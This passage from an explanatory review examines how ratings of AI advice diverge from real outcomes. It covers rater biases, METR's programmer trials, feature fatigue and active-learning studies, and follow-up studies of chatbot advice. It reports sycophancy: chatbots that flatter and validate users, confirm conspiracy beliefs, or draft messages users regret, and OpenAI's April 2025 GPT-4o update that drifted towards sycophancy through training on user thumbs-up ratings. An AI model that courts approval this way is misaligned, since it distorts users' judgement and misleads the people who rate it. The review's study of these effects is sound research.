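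There were also fewer distinct conversations than participants. The chatbots' replies were written in advance, so people who asked the same questions in the same scenario read the same text. A reply that happened to be unusually good or bad would affect up to ten people, and tests that treat all 200 participants as independent overstate the certainty of the result. However, Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight-trained chatbot did consistently better across the scenarios, so one or two odd conversations are unlikely to explain the difference.

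The researchers also checked whether Llama-3.1-70B, whose choices had trained the chatbots, was a fair stand-in for people. In ten other scenarios, 30 people each compared two stores' chatbots, and the majority picked the same store as the language model every time. The model's purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though, and a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 20 attempts. The majority's choice also doesn't show how many people disagreed. Because the check concerned choices made after the conversations, it does not show that the model responds to disappointing news as a person would.

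### When the outcome misleads the rater

Knowing the outcome can also introduce errors. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, and their outcomes. The students knew they had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had. They still rated the thinking behind a decision as better, and the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good. This outcome bias is an error because a surgeon who recommends an operation with a 95% chance of success has given the same advice whether the patient recovers or dies.

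Baron and Hershey's first experiment had only 20 participants, each of whom saw the same decisions with different outcomes and might have remembered their earlier ratings. In 2023 Aiyer and colleagues repeated it with 692 people and showed different outcomes to different people (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*). FORRT's atlas of replications lists the result as a successful replication (*Outcome bias in decision evaluation*). Professional experience may reduce outcome bias. Among 181 doctors and medical students who judged medical and other decisions, the more senior showed less of it, but the group as a whole still showed it.

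Outcome bias is easy to confuse with a reasonable use of the outcome. Baron and Hershey's students already knew the odds, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from its result. The television shopper does learn something, because discovering that the set lacks 8K resolution is good evidence that the chatbot gave false information. Hindsight therefore helps most when the adviser knew something that the rater did not. If chance alone decided the result, a rater who marks the advice down because of it is penalizing the adviser for bad luck.

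People who learn how an event turned out also tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error psychologists now call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them which of several possible outcomes had occurred, not always truthfully. They judged that outcome more likely than the other readers did. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but they could not. Fischhoff's readers were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had affected their judgments.

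The two biases can affect the same rating. Suppose a chatbot tells a buyer that a used car has a one-in-ten chance of needing a major repair within a year, and the car breaks down. Outcome bias would make the buyer think less of the advice because of the breakdown. Hindsight bias would make the buyer feel that the breakdown had been obvious, so "one in ten" would look like a mistake. A chatbot trained on such ratings might start to exaggerate every risk, although none of these experiments tested that.

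Telling raters the odds is not enough to prevent outcome bias, since Baron and Hershey's students knew the odds and still showed it. A developer could collect one rating of the reasoning before the outcome is known and another of the result afterwards. The first rating would be free of both biases, but the chatbot's false promises could still mislead the rater. Liang and colleagues' data suggest that a large difference between the two ratings would be a useful warning, because it appeared for the chatbot that misled people but not for the other chatbot.

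### How many outcomes it takes

Even a rater with neither bias needs many outcomes before luck averages out. Suppose advice A succeeds 70% of the time and advice B succeeds 50% of the time. If one person follows A and another follows B, there is a 35% chance (0.7 × 0.5) that only A succeeds and a 15% chance (0.3 × 0.5) that only B does. Otherwise, both get the same result. If ten people follow each, B still has more successes about one time in eight.

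A researcher who wants to tell them apart might accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula for the number of outcomes needed for each piece of advice is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The second bracket measures how much the outcomes of A and B scatter, and the last term is the squared difference between their success rates. Because the difference is squared, small differences take many more outcomes to detect. If A succeeded only 60% of the time, the researcher would need about 385 outcomes each for A and B.

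A reward model doesn't need 90 outcomes for every answer, because it learns from many similar answers. If raters compare A and B after seeing one outcome of each, and split evenly when the results are the same, 60% of them will prefer A. With enough comparisons, the better advice gets the higher score, so this kind of luck acts as noise.

Rare losses are more troublesome. Suppose some financial advice earns people $100 in 99 cases out of 100 and costs them $20,000 in the other. On average it loses $101, so doing nothing is better. But if raters compare the advice with doing nothing after seeing one outcome, 99% of them will prefer the advice. The reward model will score it about 4.6 points higher, and collecting more comparisons will only reinforce the mistake, because each comparison records which option came out ahead but not by how much.

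Outcomes in the shopping experiments did not depend on luck, because the specifications determined whether a television had 8K resolution. For riskier advice, simulation has an advantage over real life, because a world model can simulate the same advice many times and show the rater the average result. It would need roughly correct odds of the large loss and many runs. Even with the correct odds, 100 simulated runs of the financial advice would contain no large loss 37% of the time.

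## Ratings before and after real use

Even a good simulator leaves things out, so the obvious alternative is to have people use an option before rating it. Experts rated research ideas very differently once somebody had tried them, and shoppers liked gadgets with many features less after using them. But programmers who spent many hours with an AI tool hardly changed their opinion of it, even though they were wrong about its effect on their work.

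### Research ideas on paper and in practice

In an earlier study, experts rated an AI agent's ideas for language model research as more novel than human researchers' ideas, and on average as more exciting and more likely to work, before anyone had tried the ideas. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports what happened when people carried them out.

Forty-three researchers each received one idea, 24 from the AI agent and 19 from people. Each researcher named some preferred topics, such as safety or factual accuracy, and was given a random idea from those topics. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and could not change the core of the idea. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and the code without knowing whether a person or an AI had proposed each idea. The table shows average scores out of 10.

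| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and by 0.05 for the human ideas. On the final reviewers' scale, a 6 means noticeable improvements over established methods in some tests, and a 3 means results mostly level with them. Scores on the other three measures also fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas.

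The human ideas ended up ahead on all four measures, but chance could easily explain the lead when each idea counts once. If every review counts separately, the lead is statistically significant on every measure except novelty, but reviews of the same paper are not independent. So the first experts had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, and it is still unclear which are better.

The early scores also did little to help rank ideas from the same source. The correlation between expected and final effectiveness was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For excitement about the AI ideas, the correlation was −0.32, so the proposals that excited experts most tended to become less exciting papers. With only 24 ideas, a correlation of that size would occur by chance about one time in eight. Disagreement among reviewers weakens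 any correlation, so the true relation may be somewhat stronger than measured here.

### What the first experts could not see

Reviewers of the proposals often had to assume that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished papers could look at the results, and almost all did. They also noticed high computing costs and missing comparisons with earlier methods, both of which the proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

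Some proposals promised things that the researchers could not deliver. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Six others called for people to judge the results, but the researchers replaced these judges with automatic scoring to save time and money. In one of the six, the plan to recruit native speakers of several languages had been a major reason for the high excitement scores. A reviewer of the finished paper complained that nobody had checked the outputs by hand. Leaving out the six ideas did not change the conclusions.

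The first experts had to predict the outcome from the text they were rating, while the final experts also had evidence from outside it. The final panel was recruited separately, although some people served on both, so these are not strictly follow-up ratings. One advantage of a second panel is that most of its members had no earlier score to defend. A harsher second panel would have lowered the scores of both kinds of idea, which may explain why the human ideas also lost 0.63 points overall, but it would not explain why the AI ideas lost three times as much.

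Unequal effort might explain part of the difference. Researchers spent an average of 94 hours on the AI ideas and 113 on the human ones. But the reviewers found the papers equally faithful to the original ideas and the code equally good.

The fall in novelty scores is harder to interpret. An idea does not become less new because it fails, yet the AI ideas lost a point and the human ideas almost nothing. Reviewers may have recognised earlier work once they saw the method in full. Disappointing results may also have lowered their opinion of the ideas, much as Baron and Hershey's students thought less of decisions that ended badly. The scores cannot separate these explanations.

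All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long surpassed. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the quality of ideas from current systems. They are better evidence of how little experts can learn from a proposal alone.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, found something similar with 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained a version its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge working only from the text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and being able to retrieve further material did not prevent this. Even if the judge preferred the tested version in the other 16, random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. A tested version is not necessarily better, so the judge may have been right in some of the ten cases.

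### The price of trying an idea

Si and colleagues paid the researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for finishing, and paid reviewers $50 a review. At an average of 103 hours, carrying out one idea cost about $2,660, and reviewing it cost about another $210. The total for 43 ideas was roughly $123,000, of which only about 7% went on reviews. This excludes computing costs, which the team also covered.

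Also, 23 of the 66 recruits who started did not finish. One stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the rest gave personal reasons. Excluding the vague idea probably raises the final scores a little, since anyone who had hoped to use it would have counted it as a failure. Some of the others might have found the time for a more promising idea.

Si and colleagues suggest training a model on past results to predict how well new ideas will work. Such a model would make each rating far cheaper, but it would again replace a trial with a forecast, and training it would first require enough trials.

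### Feature fatigue

Marketing researchers had studied a similar problem twenty years earlier. *Feature Fatigue* (Thompson, Hamilton and Rust, 2005) reports three studies of how people weigh what a product can do against how easy it is to use, before and after they use it. *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives an example in which participants at first leaned towards a digital video player with 21 features over one with seven.

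Experientia's *Defeating feature fatigue* quotes a *Harvard Business Review* article by the same team, which reports that shoppers add still more features when they can customise a product. Once they have used the product, ease of use starts to matter more to them than capability. Shoppers can see from a list of features what the player can do, but not how many menus it takes to do it.

Entrepreneur's *Create a Product Your Customers Will Want* describes a study in which Rust asked college students to use video and music devices with different numbers of features. Even the most tech-savvy students preferred the simplest devices. Rust had not expected feature fatigue to affect experts as well as novices. A skilled user may master a complicated device and still find it tiresome.

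The rating after use may still be wrong. It is the user's own opinion, and someone who has just struggled with a new player knows little about the features they haven't needed yet. A feature that seems useless on the first day may prove useful on a long journey. If shoppers overrate features and new users underrate them, the value to a long-term owner lies somewhere between the two ratings. Finding it would require asking owners again after weeks or months.

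Companies have a reason to prefer the rating given before use, because it decides the sale. But CBS News' *Defeating Feature Fatigue* summarises the argument that customers who tire of a product may return it, buy from a competitor next time and complain to other people. The researchers advise companies to have people use real products or prototypes in market research. In an account by the Smith School of Business (2006), Rust similarly advises shoppers to try a product and compare several before buying. Shoppers can then find out how awkward a product is to use and whether a simpler one would do.

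### Programmers who thought they were faster

In a trial run by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, using AI did much less to correct people's opinions of it. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they were free to use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. They recorded how long each task took, and at the end they estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

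For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected, on average, to take 76 minutes with it. After the study, they believed it had taken 80 minutes, but the measured time was 119. Their error had shrunk from 43 minutes to 39 after they used AI.

The measurement is uncertain because there were only 16 programmers, and the confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Even if the slowdown were only 2%, a belief in a 20% saving would be 22 percentage points too favourable. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

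The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with AI and without. But they were wrong about the difference AI made. A finished task shows that the code works and how long it took, but not how long the same task would have taken without AI, and nobody did the same task both ways.

The programmers had recorded the times that contradicted their belief, but those times were hard to interpret. Each programmer did about 15 tasks of varying difficulty. Even across all 246 tasks, the simple averages gave a slowdown of 34%, which the researchers reduced to 19% because the tasks done with AI happened to be somewhat harder. If the true slowdown is 19% and task times vary equally for everyone, we estimate from the width of the confidence interval that about three in ten programmers would find that their own tasks went faster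 with AI, even after correcting for difficulty.

Variation explains why an individual might not notice the slowdown, but not why the group perceived such a large speedup. Participants probably began with a strong expectation of a speedup and saw nothing clear enough to change it.

The programmers may also have judged their speed by how much effort the work took. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. Screen recordings show that programmers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible. An hour spent this way may feel shorter than an hour of typing. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Rush told Davison that the study does not fully explain the gap.

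The mistaken belief could have caused some of the slowdown, because programmers who noticed that the AI was slowing them down were free to stop using it. Becker and colleagues therefore list overoptimism among five factors that probably contributed. Other factors are specific to the setting, such as very large projects that the programmers knew well, and they warn against applying the result to programmers in general.

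### Later measurements of AI's effect on programmers

AI tools have improved a great deal since early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second METR trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten programmers from the first trial took part again and now needed 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits needed 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

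The researchers think the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that he thought would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how long each task had taken.

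In a progress report, METR (2026) interprets the new data as a sign that recent models speed programmers up materially, but now considers this kind of trial unreliable. Because the tools had changed, the second trial does not show that the programmers in the first trial were right. It does show another problem with ratings after use. The more people believe in a tool, the less willing they are to work without it, which makes it harder to check whether they are right.

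Studies can avoid asking participants to give up AI by comparing two AI tools. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed, participants also didn't choose which tasks to submit. The pilot does not measure how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

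### Preference and performance

People can prefer a tool without working better with it. After the first METR trial, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that misjudged speed alone explains this, and think the programmers got some real value from it, perhaps because it made the work easier. A company that judged the assistant by how many people kept using it would rate it highly, which would be misleading about speed but not about enjoyment.

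The wording of a question can affect how much benefit people report from AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but when questions asked about the value of the work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. For example, someone who uses AI to build a chart in ten minutes may save hours compared with building it by hand, but gain little if they would not otherwise have built it.

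Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR thinks this is probably because its staff knew about the first trial and corrected for it, though they may also have corrected too much or done different work.

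The respondents did value the tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence because a language model estimated the salaries and employers receive much of the benefit of faster work. METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had both asked people about their gains from AI and measured those gains in a field experiment.

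Estimates based on records of people's work can also be too high. In another analysis, METR (2026) used transcripts of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code, an AI programming agent, to estimate how much time they had saved. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13 on the tasks where they used it. The analyst regards these figures as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain and believes the true gain was substantially lower.

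A user may also never see the extra work a tool creates for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes a 2025 survey in which most programmers felt that AI had boosted their work, while activity records showed a steep rise in the time spent reviewing code. By May 2026, records from 22,000 programmers showed that individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs and incidents had grown several times faster. These records have no control group, so AI may not be responsible for all of the growth. Still, a programmer who finishes early may rate the assistant highly while a colleague spends longer checking its code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* similarly reports that programmers with AI write much more code, but the amount of new software they release does not rise as much.

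### Classes that teach more and feel worse

Students can misjudge teaching in much the same way. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses either to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors or to classes in which students took an active part. The content and handouts were identical, and the instructor did not try to persuade anyone that either method was better. Students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less.

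These students had just sat through the class they rated, so they had used the product in full. Deslauriers told The Hechinger Report that students who hear a superstar lecturer feel that they are learning, but will not remember the material an hour later. In interviews, students complained that the active classes felt disjointed and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. A smooth explanation is pleasant to follow, but students working on a problem keep running into what they don't understand.

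A test would have shown the students how much they knew, but not how much they would have known after a lecture. They would have needed to see both groups' results to discover that the active class had taught them more. A student who scores 60% after an active class might reasonably blame the teaching, even if similar students scored 50% after a lecture.

According to *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method*, the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's summary of the study, students can discover the value of active classes for themselves over a semester, although their learning may suffer in the meantime. However, *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in classrooms with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal in the course, compared with 77% in classrooms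 with little. These students were judging the whole course, so the unfavourable impression was not confined to a single lesson. But the study compared existing classes, and students' opinions alone cannot show which group was right.

Students do not always prefer lectures. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, students felt they learned more in the active sessions, enjoyed them more, and rated the instructor as more effective. The researchers suggest that students who have already finished a degree may be better at judging their own learning, or that the subject may have made the difference. Because preferences vary, a university could not correct the error by adding a fixed number of points to the ratings of active classes.

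### When use supplies a comparison

The reviewers of finished research papers could compare new methods with established ones, because such papers normally report how the established methods performed on the same tests. The owner of a 21-feature video player can compare it with what they expected when they bought it, and can notice that they can't find the right menu without trying a second player. The programmers and physics students had no such evidence, because a program that works or a lesson that ends on time looks much the same whether the method helped or not.

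This would explain why use changed some ratings much more than others, but the evidence is indirect. None of these studies varied only the comparison. They also differ in what people judged, since the reviewers rated other people's work while the programmers and students rated their own experience. Programmers who had predicted on task after task that AI would save them time might also be reluctant to report that it slowed them down. To test the explanation, researchers could repeat the METR trial and show half of the programmers the group's average times with and without AI, corrected for difficulty, before asking them to estimate AI's effect. If they had lacked only this comparison, their estimates should move much closer to the measured effect.

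What a developer asks people after they have used a chatbot's answer also matters. A user who ran the suggested program can report whether it crashed, but to say whether the chatbot saved time, they must guess how long the task would have taken without it. Waiting another week to ask won't make that guess easier. The developer can instead randomly assign users to two versions of the chatbot and measure how long each group takes to finish the same kind of task. Users then don't have to estimate the difference, although the measurement still misses any extra work for the colleague who checks the result.

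## Follow-up studies and feedback records from deployed AI systems

Some researchers have randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation and measured the effects days or weeks later. These trials have comparison groups but are short. Chatbot companies also hold large collections of ratings from ordinary users, which cover real use but rarely show what would have happened with a different answer.

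### Advice that people followed

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then widely used in ChatGPT. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group of about one in nine chatted about hobbies or interests. Everyone answered questionnaires about mood and well-being before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later.

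At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, 59.5% had followed its advice about hobbies. People did not seem more careful when the stakes were higher. The researchers had a language model grade how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and more than 60% of people followed even the advice with the highest grades.

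Discussing a problem did not leave people better off than chatting about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score and measured how much it changed from each person's starting point. Right after the conversation, the advice group was 0.09 below the control group. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 below to 0.04 above. In every group, about 6% to 8% of people had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety than at the start.

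The researchers asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, and their well-being had also improved more. The same was true in the control group, which received advice about hobbies, so these differences don't show that the advice helped. People who follow advice may be readier to change their lives anyway, or may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Like METR's programmers, they also couldn't observe how things would have gone without the advice.

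The average follow-up ratings did not differ between the advice and control groups, which agrees with the well-being scores. So the ratings were informative when the researchers compared randomly assigned groups, although each person's rating was a poor guide to what the advice had done for them.

People's ratings straight after the conversation only partly predicted whether they followed the advice. People who said they intended to follow it were more likely to do so, as were people who found it surprising. Once the researchers accounted for these two answers, ratings of how safe, concrete or valuable the advice was did not help predict who would follow it. In an exploratory analysis, people also followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them more, but the researchers had not varied the flattery experimentally, so it may not have been the cause.

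Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the results don't show whether either conversation was better than none. Luettgau and colleagues also relied on people's own reports of following the advice. They filtered out potentially harmful messages, which would otherwise have reached 22 participants, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

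### Twelve conversations with a flattering chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people through repeated conversations. They randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to four groups. One group talked to a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed their views, one to a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides, and one to a challenging chatbot that questioned their reasoning. The fourth group had no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o.

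The people with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose from topics in which someone has done or is considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked these topics because uncritical support could do harm.

People rated each conversation after it ended. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversation more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice than users of the other two. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot kept no memory between conversations. The other ratings stayed level or fell slightly.

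Their lives outside the sessions did not improve to match. People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users spent no less time with others, but by the end they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

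Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points. In the researchers' statistical model, this smaller gap accounts for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. The model assumes that the smaller gap caused the dissatisfaction, which the trial did not test directly.

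The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence about ratings. The difference in social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory outcome. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the four main outcomes: how understood people felt by others, how open they were to being wrong, and how favourably they saw themselves. Feeling understood may also be valuable in itself, in which case the higher session ratings were not simply mistakes.

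Each rating covered a new conversation, so nobody re-rated earlier advice. People still had three weeks to notice that the advice was serving them badly and could have rated later conversations lower, but the sycophantic chatbot continued to receive higher ratings. If an evening with friends is slightly less satisfying than it might have been, a person has little reason to suspect that a chatbot is the cause. The researchers could see the difference only by comparing groups.

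In another experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, unlabeled and in random order, and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Trying all three chatbots made the difference in warmth obvious but gave people no information about later consequences.

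Google DeepMind researchers also compared session ratings with attitudes outside the conversation. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile drawn from a survey, and a third received neither. Usefulness ratings rose by about 0.14 points a day, and the rate did not differ significantly between versions.

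Over the same five days, people who used the first and third versions became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People who used the survey-based version did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts, although the difference between this version and the one without personal information was statistically clear only for experts. A developer who looked only at the usefulness ratings would have missed any such difference. But every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show that chatbots caused the decline. It also can't show whether the decline lasted, because the last measurement was on the fifth day.

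### Conversations that Claude's users approved

Users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude can give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, using automated classifiers to look for three ways a conversation might harm someone's judgement. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

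- It could distort beliefs, for instance by confirming a user's theory that the police are secretly watching them.
- It could distort value judgements, for instance by declaring a partner "toxic" without asking what the user wants from the relationship.
- It could distort actions, for instance by writing an intimate message that the user sends word for word.

Such conversations are uncommon. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a serious potential to distort beliefs, which was the most common severe form.

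Sharma and colleagues distinguished the potential for distortion from signs that it had happened, such as a user saying they had sent the message. They then compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each category with the average for all rated conversations.

| What was at risk | Approval where there was potential for distortion | Approval where there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
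| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

In the larger sample, some users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and soon regretted it. One wrote "it wasn't me". Other users adopted elaborate conspiracy theories, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most kept believing the theories.

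A badly received message gets an angry reply or none at all, so the sender learns that something went wrong. A false belief may never be tested this way, and the believer can even take a setback as further proof of the conspiracy. Waiting before asking for a rating would therefore help with the message but might do nothing about the belief. Lang and colleagues' simulated rater had a similar problem, because the hidden error messages would not have appeared in the log however long the rating was delayed.

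The records fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it, because the way actual harm was identified partly produces the result. The classifiers could recognise actual harm only from what users wrote in the same conversation. For distorted values or actions, the signs often included an expression of regret, and users who express regret are likely to give a thumbs down. For distorted beliefs, they included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and users who say this are likely to give a thumbs up. A user who sent a message and regretted it a week later, without telling Claude, would not be counted.

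The finding about potential harm does not depend on users' regret, but it has other limits. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to the whole conversation, so a user may have approved of 30 useful replies and disliked the one the classifier flagged. Users also choose whether to rate, and they didn't see a less distorting reply to the same message, which they might have liked just as much. The pattern did hold across subject areas, so it can't be due only to higher ratings for conversations about topics such as relationships.

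Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model (also called a reward model) would favour distorting replies. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such replies, then picked the reply that the preference model scored highest from samples of increasing size. Larger samples select more strongly for whatever the model scores highly, but the share of distorting replies hardly changed. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies, therefore neither favoured distortion, as users appeared to, nor corrected for it.

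### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI saw more directly how training on user approval can affect a model. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

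OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores that training tries to raise. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the post reports no experiment that removed only the new signal.

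Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had staff try the model, and ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. The automated test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the users' approval, and it released the model, a decision it later described as wrong.

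The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the same kind of rating had helped train the model. Any bias towards agreement that the model had learned from users would therefore have improved its test result.

OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. User feedback, which had helped cause the problem, also helped expose it. OpenAI does not say why the wider release revealed what the A/B test had missed. Users who knew the old version may have noticed the change, and people could compare examples with one another.

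The episode is only one piece of evidence in favour of expert testers. OpenAI published an account of it because the release went wrong, and companies have less reason to write about releases that made testers uneasy but caused no problems.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change how it collects and uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. The post's list of improvements does not include a way to measure long-term satisfaction.

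Researchers at other companies have since pointed out the same weakness. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues wrote that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, and suggested that their findings may expose a flaw in training on such data. The Google DeepMind team argues for studying people over repeated use instead of in single sessions. Neither statement commits a company to training on later ratings.

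Measuring long-term satisfaction might not have prevented the problem. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people still rated the sycophantic chatbot higher in the third week. If users stay pleased with flattery, later satisfaction ratings will reward it too. Questions about the rest of their lives, such as how their friendships are going, may be more informative, but a developer would need randomly assigned groups to separate the chatbot's effect from other influences.

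### People who do not come back

A later rating also requires a user who is still willing and able to give it. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters, friends or romantic partners. About a year later, 439 of them (37%) answered a second survey.

Most of the missing people were no longer active on Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them, rather than unwilling to take part. About 60% of the original group had become inactive, which implies that roughly nine in ten of those still active took part. But the people who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start, had reported lower well-being and were more often single than those who did not. With other characteristics held equal, a person whose use was one standard deviation more intensive had about 37% lower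 odds of returning. So the survey was most likely to lose heavy users, whose experience matters most to a study of heavy use.

Among those who returned, people who remained more engaged with chatbots had slightly lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots displace human company, but the survey can't rule out the reverse, that people with less company turn to chatbots.

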